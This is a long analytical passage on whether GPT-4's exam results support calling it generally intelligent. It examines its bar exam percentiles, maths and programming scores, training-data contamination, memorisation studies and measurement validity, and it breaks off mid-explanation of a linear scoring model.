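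Judging a machine by its work also has some merit. Real jobs include problems that nobody wrote down in advance, instructions that turn out to be wrong, and customers who change their minds. A machine can't prepare for all of this by training on old exam papers. If a single system did most human jobs well for several years, it would be very hard to deny that it was generally intelligent.

However, the charter uses the plural "systems". A thousand narrow programs, each better than people at one job, could together outperform humans at most work, though none of them would be general, just as Deep Blue wasn't. It seems unlikely that OpenAI meant to include such a collection, but its definition doesn't exclude it.

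A system can also be generally intelligent without meeting the charter's definition. A ten-year-old can learn a new game, follow a story and find her way home, but she is worse than adults at almost every job. Even a very capable adult doesn't outperform other people at most jobs, because she has only learned one or two. So GPT-4's failure to meet the definition doesn't show that it lacked general intelligence.

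The value of work also changes when machines can do it. Companies once employed many people to do calculations by hand. Computers now do those calculations so cheaply that nobody could make a living from them. If "economically valuable" means valuable at today's prices, then each job that machines take over no longer counts, and the standard for AGI keeps rising. The charter could avoid this by counting the jobs that existed in a particular year, such as 2018, but it doesn't specify one.

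The charter's definition makes more sense as a way to identify when AI would transform the economy. OpenAI had good reason to care about that because its mission was to make sure that everyone benefited. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead describes AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". That wording avoids the problems with prices and adoption, but it doesn't explain how to tell whether a machine is smarter than a person. The obvious way is to give both the same exam, which OpenAI had done with GPT-4.

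## What GPT-4 scored on the bar exam and the olympiads

When OpenAI released GPT-4, it published the model's results on more than 30 exams and contests written for people. The bar exam result became famous, but scores varied widely across the tests. GPT-4 scored among the top entrants in the semifinal of a national biology olympiad, but did about as well as random guessing in a maths competition for teenagers.

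The table gives some of OpenAI's figures, with those of GPT-4's predecessor for comparison.

| Exam | GPT-4 | GPT-4's percentile | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA Biology Olympiad, 2020 semifinal | 87 / 150 | 99th–100th | 43 |
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298 / 400 | about 90th | 213 |
| GRE Writing | 4 / 6 | about 54th | 4 |
| AMC 12 (maths competition) | 60 / 150 | 45th–66th | 30 |
| AP Calculus BC | 4 / 5 | 43rd–59th | 1 |
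| AP English Literature | 2 / 5 | 8th–22nd | 2 |
| AMC 10 (maths competition) | 30 / 150 | 6th–12th | 36 |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | rating of 392 | below 5th | 260 |

A percentile is the percentage of a group of test-takers, called the *reference population*, who scored lower. Some entries are ranges because many people get the same mark. For example, about 15% of pupils who take AP Biology get a 5, the top mark, so GPT-4's 5 put it between the 85th and 100th percentiles.

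People can support opposite verdicts on GPT-4 by choosing different rows from a table like this. Musk's lawyers chose three of the better results. An opponent could choose the maths competition, or the programming site Leetcode, where GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy problems but only 3 of 45 hard ones.

### How OpenAI ran the exams

OpenAI used recent official exam papers where they were public, and otherwise bought commercial study books with practice exams. It did not train GPT-4 specifically for the exams.

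For multiple-choice questions, the prompt began with questions from a similar exam, each with an explanation and the correct answer. GPT-4 then wrote an explanation for the new question and chose an answer. Human candidates don't get worked examples during the exam, but most have done practice papers, so giving GPT-4 examples seems fair enough.

A bigger worry is that researchers can keep adjusting a prompt until the score goes up. OpenAI guarded against this by getting two papers for most multiple-choice exams. It tried out its methods on one and gave GPT-4 the other once for the final score. It had no second paper for the biology olympiad, so it used the method it had worked out on AP Biology. It reran the final AMC papers after finding a bug that had cut GPT-4's answers short.

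For written answers, OpenAI gave GPT-4 a simple prompt and one attempt at each. Prompts for formal essays included one excellent GRE essay to stop GPT-4 from writing too tersely. For each kind of essay, OpenAI hired one or two people with experience grading it, and it graded the more technical answers itself using the official marking guides.

OpenAI described the diagrams in words for all the written questions and the whole biology paper, trying to be "as objective as possible". Working out what matters in a diagram is often part of the question, so whoever describes it has already done some of that work. In the other multiple-choice papers, GPT-4 saw the images. OpenAI also tested a version without vision, which got only a meaningless file name in place of each image. This made little difference on most exams, but the GRE Quantitative score fell from 163 to 157 (from about the 80th percentile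 to the 62nd).

The scores come from different versions of GPT-4. OpenAI ran most of the multiple-choice questions on a version from 1 March 2023, the written questions on one from 23 February, and the biology exam on one from 16 December 2022.

This may not matter much on average, since human feedback training barely changed GPT-4's average multiple-choice score. But it changed some individual scores a lot. The share of right answers rose from 58% to 72% on AP Chemistry and fell from 90% to 77% on AP Microeconomics. OpenAI published no margins of error, and these swings suggest that a single exam score could easily be off by several points.

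### A maths score that guessing would match

The AMC 10 is a competition for American school pupils. They have 75 minutes to answer 25 multiple-choice questions, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *AMC 10 / AMC 12 The Official Teacher's Manual* (2025). Each question has five options. A right answer earns 6 points, a blank earns 1.5 and a wrong answer earns nothing, according to AoPS Wiki.

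OpenAI's method produced a letter for every question, so GPT-4's 30 points mean that it got five questions right. Someone who guessed every answer would also expect to get a fifth of them right:

25 × 1/5 × 6 = 30 points

A pupil who left all 25 questions blank would have scored 37.5 points, more than GPT-4. The test gives 1.5 points for each blank answer to discourage guessing. A blind guess is worth 1.2 points on average, so guessing is better than leaving a blank only if the pupil can rule out at least two of the five options. GPT-4 might have scored slightly higher if OpenAI had let it skip questions, but only if it could tell which ones it was likely to get wrong.

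Luck makes a considerable difference on a test with 25 questions. If someone guesses every answer, the number they get right has a standard deviation (a measure of spread around the average) of √(25 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 2, or 12 points. GPT-3.5 and the version of GPT-4 without vision both scored 36 points, so their scores are also well within the range of guessing.

GPT-4's 60 points on the AMC 12 mean it got ten questions right, which a guesser would manage only about once in 60 tries. Oddly, it did better on the AMC 12 than on the AMC 10, even though the AMC 12 is open to older pupils, but the gap may be mostly luck. A model that could solve 30% of such questions would quite often get five right on one paper and ten on another.

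The AMC 10 percentile ranks GPT-4 only against students in tenth grade or below who chose, or whose teachers chose, to enter a maths competition. Scoring below the 12th percentile of that group doesn't mean that GPT-4 was worse at maths than most teenagers, many of whom might also do no better than guessing. OpenAI also had to estimate the percentiles from the 2021 results, because the 2022 results had not yet been published.

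GPT-4 did better on SAT Math, a university admission test, than on the mathematics competitions. It scored 700 out of 800, which put it at about the 89th percentile. The most likely reason for the difference is that SAT questions are mostly of familiar types, while competition questions usually need an idea that the pupil has to find. This fits GPT-4's poor results on ARC. For anyone who defines AGI by the ability to handle unfamiliar problems, the AMC 10 result is probably more informative than the bar exam result.

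It also shows how far GPT-4 was from the standard of the International Mathematical Olympiad, which later models reached. Only about the top 6% of AMC 10 entrants qualify for the next American round, and the olympiad is several steps harder than that round.

### Biology and programming

GPT-4 earned only 58% of the marks in the biology olympiad semifinal, but the exam is so hard for people that this put it in the top 1%. The pupils who take it have already done well in an earlier round, so a 99th percentile means much more here than on an exam that anyone can enter. GPT-3.5's score of 43 out of 150 would have put it at about the 32nd percentile of the same group.

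This may be the most impressive result on OpenAI's list, but it comes from one run of an unfinished version of the model, with the diagrams described in words. The exam was also from 2020, so it could have been in the training data.

GPT-4's average Codeforces rating of 392 makes it look a little worse than it was. Codeforces rates programmers with the Elo system, also used in chess, which raises or lowers a rating after each contest. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on ten contests of about six problems each, allowing ten attempts at every problem, and simulated entering each contest repeatedly until the rating settled. GPT-4 solved nothing in roughly half of these simulations, which gave it a rating of 0, and OpenAI included those zeros in the average. Its rating in its best contest was about 1300. The average therefore doesn't describe a typical contest, although a model that solves nothing about half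 the time is clearly not a good programmer.

### What GPT-4 did in the bar exam

Most American states require new lawyers to pass a bar exam, and many use the Uniform Bar Exam. It takes 12 hours over two days and has three parts:

- 200 multiple-choice questions, worth 200 points
- six essay questions about legal problems, worth 120 points
- two practical tasks, such as writing a memo from a file of documents, worth 80 points

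Pass marks range from 260 to 273, and 270 is enough in most of the states that use the exam.

OpenAI left this exam to two legal scholars and two people from Casetext, a company that made AI for lawyers. Their published paper, *GPT-4 passes the bar exam* (Katz, Bommarito and colleagues, 2024), reports 157 points for the multiple-choice questions, 84 for the essays and 56 for the practical tasks. The total is 297, one point less than OpenAI's figure.

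GPT-4 answered 75.7% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 68% for the average student on the examiners' practice platform. It did best on contracts, with 88%, and did worse than the average student on torts (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) and constitutional law.

For the written parts, Katz and colleagues changed the format slightly. A human candidate gets an essay question with three or four sub-questions and answers them all together, but GPT-4 got the sub-questions one at a time because it gave more detailed answers that way. It still made mistakes. For example, like many law students, it misapplied the Rule Against Perpetuities, an old limit on how far into the future someone can control who inherits property.

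The practical tasks are set in invented states with their own laws, and candidates must use only the documents provided, even where these conflict with real law. Katz and colleagues expected GPT-4 to struggle with this and to bring in real cases from its training data, and were surprised that it mostly did neither. This is modest evidence that GPT-4 could work from rules it had only just read, as in-context learning requires.

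### The 90th percentile of which group?

*GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam* (2023), an announcement from Katz's university, Illinois Tech, placed GPT-4 in the 90th percentile, as OpenAI had the day before. But OpenAI gave no source for its figure, and the National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, doesn't publish percentiles.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for a source for GPT-4's reported percentile. The best candidate was a footnote, in an early draft by Katz and colleagues, that mentioned an online percentile chart. Reuters' *Stellar or so-so?* (2023) identifies the benchmark as the February 2019 bar exam in Illinois.

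The same bar exam score earns a higher percentile in February than in July. Most law graduates take the exam in July, while many of those who take it in February have already failed it, and people who repeat the exam tend to score much lower. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. The middle score in Illinois was about 264 in February 2019 and about 282 in July 2018.

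Martínez compared GPT-4's scores with those of several groups:

| Reference population | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays and practical tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates in Illinois | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates in Illinois | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| People taking the exam for the first time | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| People who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's answers are the same in every row, and which row to use depends on what the percentile is meant to show. According to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez thinks the most accurate comparison is with first-time candidates, or with people who passed if the aim is to compare GPT-4 with actual lawyers. The February group is probably not the right comparison for any question about GPT-4's intelligence.

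Katz and Bommarito told Reuters that they stood by the 90th percentile and considered it conservative, because they had left out GPT-4's high essay scores and had used results from before the pandemic, which may have set law students back. The second reason is somewhat persuasive if candidates did get worse. But neither reason justifies comparing GPT-4 with a group made up largely of people who had already failed the exam.

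Even a correct percentile means less on the bar exam than on most tests because, as Martínez points out, candidates gain little by scoring above the pass mark. A student applying to a famous law school has reason to score as high as she can on the admission test, but she can stop studying for the bar exam once she is confident of passing.

### From a score to a percentile

Nobody publishes the scores of first-time candidates one by one, so Martínez had to estimate the last two rows. He assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. The percentile then depends only on how many standard deviations the score is from the mean:

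*z* = (*x* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *x* is the score, *μ* is the mean and *σ* is the standard deviation. A standard table gives the share of people who fall below any value of *z*. For example, half of people fall below a *z* of 0.

First-time candidates average 143.8 on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam. Examiners adjust the marks for the written parts to have about the same mean and spread, so the average for the whole exam is about 287.6.

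Martínez estimated the standard deviation by solving the formula for *σ* and using the New York pass rate. As an illustration, if 27% of first-time candidates score below the New York pass mark of 266, the table gives a *z* of about −0.61, so *σ* is (266 − 287.6) / −0.61, or about 35. Martínez's published percentiles fit a standard deviation of about 35.

GPT-4's score of 298 is then (298 − 287.6) / 35 = 0.30 standard deviations above the mean, and about 62% of first-time candidates score below that. This percentage doesn't depend much on the standard deviation, because GPT-4's score was close to the mean. A standard deviation of 30 would put GPT-4 at the 64th percentile, and one of 40 would put it at the 60th.

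To compare GPT-4 only with people who passed, Martínez removed everyone who scored below 270, about 31% of the group. Another 31% of the original group scored between 270 and GPT-4's 298. That is 31 out of the remaining 69, which puts GPT-4 at the 45th percentile of those who passed.

In his abstract, however, Martínez gives this figure as about the 48th percentile. He probably rounded the score of 298 to 300, which is at the 48th percentile in another of his tables. The 45th is the better figure for 298.

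Martínez's estimate for the written parts, the 15th percentile of those who passed, is probably a little too low. He got it by removing everyone who scored below 135 on those parts, as if they had all failed. But the exam generally has no minimum for each part, and some people pass with weak essays and strong multiple-choice answers. Martínez admits that the assumption is implausible and expects the errors on the two halves to cancel out, though that wouldn't correct the figure for the written half. If scores on the two halves had a correlation of 0.7 (an assumed value), GPT-4 would be at about the 20th percentile, which is still a weak result for the half of the exam closest to what lawyers do.

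### Who graded the essays

All these percentiles depend on GPT-4's reported score being correct. Martínez repeated the multiple-choice part 50 times, and GPT-4 got 75.6% right on average, almost exactly what Katz and colleagues had found. He was much less confident about the 140 points for the written parts.

Two of the researchers had graded these themselves, a law professor and a practising lawyer. They compared GPT-4's answers with "representative good answers" that states publish after each exam. Martínez lists several ways in which this differed from real grading:

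- Official graders have a detailed guide to the points each answer should cover, and Katz and colleagues don't mention using one.
- Nobody knows what marks the "good answers" received. The state of Maryland says only that the people who wrote them passed.
- Official graders have special training, and they first grade 30 sample essays without knowing who wrote them, to make sure they all apply the same standard.

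The conversion from marks to points is also doubtful. GPT-4 averaged 4.2 out of 6 on both written parts. Katz and colleagues seem to have converted this proportionally, since 4.2/6 of 120 is 84 and 4.2/6 of 80 is 56. In a real exam, the number of points a 4.2 earns depends on how everyone else did on the same essays.

Martínez was also suspicious because the reported bar exam result rose by 80 percentile points from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, while the marks for GRE Writing and the two AP English exams didn't rise at all. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a bar exam essay mostly requires the writer to know legal rules and apply them to a set of facts, and GPT-4 could easily have improved at that without getting better at discussing a poem.

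Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce the official process. They say they debated every mark and tried to be strict, and that colleagues who graded some of the answers gave the same marks or higher. They also put all of GPT-4's answers online so readers could judge them.

Their main defence is that only very large errors would change the result. GPT-4 scored 157 points on the multiple-choice questions, so it needed only 113 of the 200 points for writing to reach 270. By the same proportion, that is an average of 3.4 out of 6, compared with the 4.2 it received. Martínez agrees that the grading would have to be wildly wrong for GPT-4 to have failed.

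GPT-4's percentiles are much more sensitive to scoring errors than its passing result. Martínez calculates that if GPT-4's true score on the written parts were nine points lower, its percentile among first-time candidates on those parts would fall from the 42nd to the 24th.

### What a better prompt would do

The score also depended on the prompt. When Martínez gave GPT-4 each multiple-choice question with almost no instructions, it got 70.9% right. With a carefully written prompt that included solved examples, it got 79.5% right. Among first-time candidates, those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles for this part of the exam.

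The better prompt would have raised GPT-4's multiple-choice score by about six points, to 164. With the same written score, its total would be 304, at about the 68th percentile of first-time candidates and the 54th of those who passed.

This matters for definitions of AGI that set a threshold in percentiles. DeepMind's scale puts its "Competent" level at the 50th percentile of "skilled adults". If those adults are people who have passed the bar, GPT-4 was just below that level with the prompts that Katz and colleagues used, and would probably have been just above it with Martínez's best prompt.

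## Whether GPT-4 had seen the questions

OpenAI took most of its exams from published papers and study books, and GPT-4 learned from an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web. If that text included the exam questions, GPT-4 could have remembered answers without working them out. Researchers call it contamination when a model's training data contains test questions or close copies of them.

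Nobody calls it cheating when students practise on past papers. A law student who works through a thousand old questions soon forgets the exact wording of nearly all of them and remembers mostly the law, which is what the exam is supposed to test. A language model can be trained on far more old questions, often with several people's answers to each, and can sometimes repeat them word for word. Nobody outside OpenAI can look up which questions GPT-4 was trained on, whereas we can ask a student which papers she has seen.

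Contamination doesn't always raise a score. *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?*, by Roberts, Thakur and colleagues, distinguishes contamination from memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce text it was trained on. A question may have appeared once in GPT-4's training data without helping the model answer it later.

Tests are hard to keep out of training data, even when test makers and developers both try. BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, has a special marker in every file so that developers can find the files and leave them out. Parts of it got into GPT-4's training data anyway, and OpenAI dropped the benchmark from the published results. OpenAI also deliberately trained GPT-4 on practice problems from two well-known maths benchmarks to make it better at maths, though not on the test questions of the benchmark whose score it reported.

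### How OpenAI checked

OpenAI searched GPT-4's pre-training data for the exam questions in four steps:

1. Remove all spaces and symbols from the question and from the training text, leaving only letters and numbers.
2. Pick three strings of 50 characters at random from the question, or use the whole question if it is shorter than that.
3. Flag the question if any of the three strings appears anywhere in the training text.
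4. Work out the exam score again without the flagged questions, and publish the lower of the two scores.

Suppose an exam contains this invented question: "A baker sells 48 loaves in the morning and half as many in the afternoon. How many loaves does the baker sell that day?" After the first step, it begins

Abakersells48loavesinthemorningandhalfasmanyinthea

and those are its first 50 characters. If the training data contains the same question word for word, the search will find it.

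Suppose instead that the training data contains a question about a florist who sells 48 roses in the morning and half as many in the afternoon, with otherwise identical wording. The answer is still 72. But the longest stretch of text shared by the two questions, from the end of "loaves" or "roses" to "How many", is 48 characters long. No string of 50 characters can match, so the check counts the question as new.

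In AI Snake Oil's *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call the method "superficial and sloppy" for this reason. They suggest measuring how similar two questions are in meaning, which a program can do by turning each text into a list of numbers and comparing the lists. That would probably catch the florist example. Somebody would still have to choose a cutoff for similarity, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit there is no objective way to do so.

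The Kaitchup's *The Decontaminated Evaluation of GPT-4* adds that a long bar exam question may contain 1,500 different strings of 50 characters, of which OpenAI looked at three. This doesn't matter if the training data contains the whole question, because then any string will match. It matters for partial copies, such as a blog post that quotes a few sentences. If a share *f* of the question's strings are in the training data, the chance that all three samples miss them is

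(1 − *f*)³

With a fifth of the question online, the check would miss it about 51% of the time.

The check can also flag questions that GPT-4 hadn't seen. It looked at the text of the questions and ignored the answers, so a question could be flagged just because it quotes a famous poem. OpenAI didn't search the human feedback data from the second stage of training, reasoning that it was far smaller than the data from the first stage and unlikely to contain any particular question.

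### What the check found

The share of flagged questions varied a great deal. The scores below are for the version of GPT-4 with vision.

| Exam | Flagged | Score on all questions | Score without flagged questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 0% | 298 | 298 |
| USA Biology Olympiad semifinal | 3% | 87 | 87 |
| AMC 10 | 4% | 30 | 31 |
| AMC 12 | 4% | 60 | 62 |
| SAT Math | 7% | 710 | 700 |
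| GRE Verbal | 25% | 169 | 169 |
| GRE Quantitative | 35% | 163 | 165 |
| LSAT | 39% | 163 | 169 |
| AP US History | 73% | 5 | 5 |
| GRE Writing | 100% | 4 | – |

The Kaitchup adds up OpenAI's figures and finds that about 13% of all the questions were flagged. The total is rough because the 400 "questions" it counts for the bar exam are really points.

The oddest result was on the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, where removing the flagged questions raised GPT-4's score from 163 to 169, or from about the 88th percentile to the 97th. GPT-4 had answered 84% of the unflagged questions correctly (51 of 61), but only 64% of the flagged ones (25 of 39).

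The flagged questions were probably harder than the rest, since seeing a question is unlikely to have made GPT-4 worse at it. The 169 isn't a real LSAT score because it leaves out 39% of the questions, so OpenAI was right to publish the 163.

On the AMC 12, GPT-4 got 42% of the unflagged questions right and 0% of the flagged ones. Only 4% of the exam's 25 questions were flagged, which is one question, so we can learn almost nothing from the 0%. The Kaitchup nevertheless gives this as an example of how extremely the results can vary.

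OpenAI concluded from such comparisons that contamination had little effect on the results, since removing flagged questions lowered scores about as often as it raised them. This is decent evidence that GPT-4 wasn't simply reciting answers to questions that appeared word for word in its training data. It is much weaker evidence about reworded questions, which would have ended up in the "clean" group. If the training data included versions of many questions in both groups, comparing the groups wouldn't reveal it.

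### Old problems and new ones

A better test compares GPT-4's results on problems written before and after its training cutoff of September 2021, after which almost no text entered its training data. GPT-4 can't have memorised a problem that nobody had written yet. If it does well on the earlier problems and badly on equally hard later ones, memorisation is the likely explanation.

Soon after GPT-4's release, Horace He tested it on the easiest problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Narayanan and Kapoor report that it solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the ten recent ones. Chance is an implausible explanation, because ten successes spread at random over the 20 problems would all fall on the old ones only about once in 185,000 tries.

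Narayanan and Kapoor then looked more closely at 2021 and found that GPT-4 could regularly solve easy problems from before 5 September but none from after 12 September. When they gave it only the title of a problem, it produced a link to the exact contest the problem came from. It had no access to the internet, so it must have memorized the link.

These tests were small and informal. Roberts and colleagues did a much larger one, with Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and problems from Project Euler, a site with mathematical puzzles that people normally solve by writing a program. For each Codeforces problem, GPT-4 wrote a program, and the researchers ran it on the site's test cases, which are inputs with known correct outputs. The pass rate is the share of test cases that the program got right. For Project Euler, GPT-4 just had to give the answer.

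On Codeforces, GPT-4's pass rate was 37% for problems from before the training cutoff and 16% for later ones. GPT-3.5's pass rate fell from 27% to 13%. On Project Euler, neither model solved any of the 73 problems from after the cutoff.

Roberts and colleagues also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A model that relies on memory should do better on problems that people have copied many times, but only if the copies existed when the model was trained. The results matched this prediction. For problems published before the cutoff, GPT-4's odds of success were 4.5% higher on Codeforces and 47.8% higher on Project Euler for each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the count. For problems published after the cutoff, the count had no significant relationship with success.

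The odds of success are the chance of succeeding divided by the chance of failing. If GPT-4 had a 50% chance of solving a problem, the odds would be 1. Increasing those odds by 47.8% would raise the chance to about 60%, while increasing them by 4.5% would raise it to only about 51%. So popularity made a big difference on Project Euler and a small one on Codeforces.

To check whether the newer problems were simply harder, Roberts and colleagues compared official difficulty ratings, and the topics of the Codeforces problems, from before and after the cutoff. They found no significant change in either. But the typical input in the public test cases grew from 18 characters to 38, which may have made them harder to pass. The researchers say they can't rule out other hidden differences, though any such difference would also have to explain why a problem's popularity on GitHub stopped predicting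 GPT-4's results at the same time.

GPT-4 almost certainly memorized some programming problems, but it's less clear what this implies for the exams. Programmers post solutions to contest problems all over the web, while fewer people post full answers to a chemistry paper from a study book. GPT-4's Codeforces pass rate fell by half on new problems, but this doesn't mean its exam scores would fall by half on new questions.

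GPT-4 still passed 16% of the test cases on new problems, and it did better on the easy problems than on the hard ones, as people do. A model that could only recite memorized answers would not be expected to show that difference.

### Familiar tasks with unfamiliar rules

A model can depend on memory even if it has never seen the exact question. Someone who has learned the multiplication table by heart can answer "seven times eight" in any wording without knowing how to multiply. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested whether GPT-4 relied on memory in this way by changing the rules of 11 kinds of task it was good at.

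One task was adding two-digit numbers in base 9, where the digits stop at 8 and the number after 8 is written 10. The method is the same as in ordinary addition, except that you carry at nine instead of ten. To add 45 and 27, you start with 5 + 7, which is twelve, or one nine and three units. You write 3 and carry 1. Then 4 + 2 + 1 is 7, so the answer is 73, instead of 72 as in base 10.

The table shows some of GPT-4's results when the researchers told it to think step by step.

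| Task | Usual rules | Changed rules |
|---|---|---|
| Adding two-digit numbers | 98% in base 10 | 39% in base 9 |
| Working out what a Python program does | 74% when lists start at position 0 | 25% when they start at position 1 |
| Deciding whether a conclusion follows | 99% with sensible premises | 83% with premises that contradict common sense |
| Finding three objects on a map | 98% on a normal map | 9% on a map turned by 180 degrees |
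| Deciding whether a chess opening is legal | 88% on a normal board | 54% with knights and bishops swapped |
| Writing code that draws an object | 86% upright | 51% upside down |

The chess result is worse than it looks. Half of the openings were legal, so someone who guessed would score 50%.

GPT-4 usually knew the new rules but often failed to apply them. Wu and colleagues checked this by asking it simpler questions about the rules, such as where the knights and bishops now stood, or what number comes after a given one in base 9. It got the chess questions right every time and the base 9 questions right 90% of the time.

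GPT-4 did better with rules that are common in writing. Base 8 is further from ordinary arithmetic than base 9, but programmers use it more, and GPT-4 did better in it, scoring 60%. Its accuracy also fell faster in base 9 than in base 10 as the numbers got longer. With four-digit numbers it still scored 83% in base 10, but only 15% in base 9. This is roughly what you would expect if GPT-4 had partly memorised ordinary addition and had to work out the rest.

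But GPT-4 did more than recite. It got 39% of base 9 sums right, which hardly anyone could do by guessing. When Wu and colleagues put 16 worked examples in the prompt, its score rose to 88%. This is a good example of in-context learning, although GPT-4 needed a lot of help with a task it could already do in another form. The researchers say that reasoning and reciting can coexist and lie on a continuum.

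One objection is that people would do worse on the changed tasks too. Most adults have never added in base 9 and would make plenty of mistakes at first. Wu and colleagues reply that people could get the answers right with enough time to think and correct themselves. That seems true of base 9 and the upside-down map, but they didn't test any people, and it would have been better to check. Some of the changed tasks may also be harder for anybody. Sums in base 9, for example, have slightly more digits on average.

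The results may also overstate how well GPT-4 handles unfamiliar rules. It had probably seen some examples of them, since people write about base 9 and some programming languages count from 1. The gap might be wider for rules it had never seen.

These experiments don't show that GPT-4 had seen any exam question. Most exams use the usual rules, and a model that could add only in base 10 would still deserve its marks in an arithmetic exam. The results matter more for the claim that GPT-4 was *generally* intelligent, because they suggest that a high score on a familiar task was a poor guide to its performance on a slightly different one.

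### Scores that memory doesn't explain

The bar exam result, which people quote most, is probably one of the less contaminated ones. The check flagged nothing in the exam, and Narayanan and Kapoor, who are otherwise very critical, think the test was new to GPT-4. They infer this from OpenAI's remark that outside collaborators had run it, and they say that details are scant. This evidence is weaker than a dated list of questions would be, but nobody seems to have found signs that GPT-4 had memorised the exam.

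GPT-4's very low Codeforces rating also can't reflect questions it had already seen, because OpenAI used recent contests. The AMC papers, from 2022, were new too. Several of GPT-4's worst results were on questions it can't have seen, which is a little suspicious, since earlier exposure may have raised its other scores. But these contests also used unfamiliar problems, which are hard for GPT-4 anyway, so either explanation could be right.

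The AP exams provide better evidence in GPT-4's favour. For the written parts, OpenAI used the 2022 questions, which came out after the cutoff. On those parts, GPT-4 earned 95% of the marks in US History and 85% in Biology, but only 50% in Calculus and 39% in English Literature. Outside graders marked the history essays. GPT-4 could hardly have got such high marks by remembering answers to questions that didn't exist yet, although it had surely read a great deal about the same historical events.

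Oddly, the check flagged four of those five history questions from 2022. A small amount of later text did get into the training data, but the more likely reason is that history questions quote old documents and repeat the same instructions every year. If so, many of the flags on OpenAI's list were false alarms, and the 73% for US History overstates how much of the exam GPT-4 had seen.

GPT-4 was also harder to confuse than its predecessor in one brief test. Melanie Mitchell had changed some details of a business school exam question in a way that wouldn't fool a person, but the change fooled ChatGPT when it ran on GPT-3.5. A reader of AI Snake Oil then tried Mitchell's prompt on GPT-4 and reported that it answered correctly every time. Because the test used a single question, it shows only that GPT-4 didn't share that weakness, and Wu and colleagues found many others.

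Narayanan and Kapoor also point to a study by Microsoft and OpenAI that tested GPT-4 on medical exam questions behind a paywall, which were less likely to be in the training data. This is a sensible precaution but not a perfect one, since people copy paywalled material.

Memorization probably raised some of GPT-4's scores, but it can't explain all of them. The biology olympiad result is one of the harder ones to judge, because the exam predates the training cutoff and the check, which flagged only 3% of it, can't rule out reworded copies.

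### Tests made of new questions

FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam, two very difficult benchmarks, keep their questions secret to avoid contamination. But Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) point out in *MathArena* that outsiders then can't check the results, and that the owners may give only some companies access. Secret questions are also expensive. Humanity's Last Exam needed $500,000 in prizes to attract contributors.

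Changing the names and numbers in old questions is easier than writing new ones. A model can then no longer succeed by repeating a memorised answer, but one that has memorised the method for that question will still have an advantage.

MathArena uses mathematics competitions instead, because their organisers write new problems every year and try to make sure they are original. Balunovic and colleagues run the leading models on each competition within hours or days of its end, before any company could train on the problems. They give each model four attempts at every problem, report the average, and mark any model that came out after the competition.

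This also let them measure contamination in older tests. They compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, the American competition that follows the AMC, and used human entrants' scores to adjust for differences in difficulty. If the top 10% of pupils scored about the same in both years, for example, a model at that level should too. Many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher on the 2024 edition than the human scores predicted, and one scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller for the HMMT, a less famous competition that is probably less common in training data.

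The questions in new competitions aren't always new either. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web and found problems similar to eight of the 30 in the 2025 AIME and to one in that year's HMMT. Most of these were easy, and the researchers don't think they affected the overall results.

Within a year, the leading models were too good for most of these competitions. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), MathArena now also includes contests that require full proofs, questions based on the latest research papers, and proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Models can't search the web while answering the research questions, because they might find the paper containing the answer. For one Hungarian university contest, the organisers had an AI's solutions graded without telling the jury where they came from. GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad,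 so contamination can't be the general explanation for language models' success in mathematics.

GPT-4 never had a MathArena score. Balunovic and colleagues leave out non-reasoning models because these consistently do worse, but they report that GPT-4's successor, GPT-4o, scored less than 10% on the February 2025 HMMT. GPT-4 would probably have done no better.

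## Whether an exam measures the same thing in a machine

Suppose that GPT-4 had seen none of its exam questions in training and that every reported score was right. Anyone who wants to conclude that GPT-4 was intelligent, or good at law, still needs an argument. It usually goes like this:

1. People who score this high on the exam nearly always have a wider ability, such as the ability to do a junior lawyer's work.
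2. GPT-4 scored this high.
3. The exam tracks that ability in machines in the same way as in people.
4. So GPT-4 has the ability.

People rarely state the third premise, because nobody needs it for human candidates. Bar examiners don't check whether a candidate can remember what a client told her last week, because nearly everyone who can pass the exam can. GPT-4 passed but could not remember last week's conversation, so it lacked at least one ability that nearly all people who pass have.

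### Construct validity and measurement invariance

Psychologists use the word "construct" for something they can't observe directly, such as intelligence or reading ability. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers say it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes several kinds of evidence for it. The questions should cover all the important parts of the ability, and the scores should predict how people do in real settings. Scores should also correlate with other tests of the same ability, and only with those.

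A test can be valid for one group and not for another. To compare two groups, researchers need *measurement invariance*, which means that a score has the same meaning in both. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, give the formal definition:

*F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*)

Here *X* is the score, *ξ* is the ability, *g* is the group and *F* is the probability distribution of scores. The equation means that test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of getting any particular score, whichever group they belong to. A test of arithmetic word problems in English fails this condition for native speakers and recent immigrants, because a pupil who is still learning English will tend to score lower than a native speaker who is equally good at arithmetic.

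In the simplest model, a score depends on ability in a straight line:

score = *α* + *λ* × ability + random error

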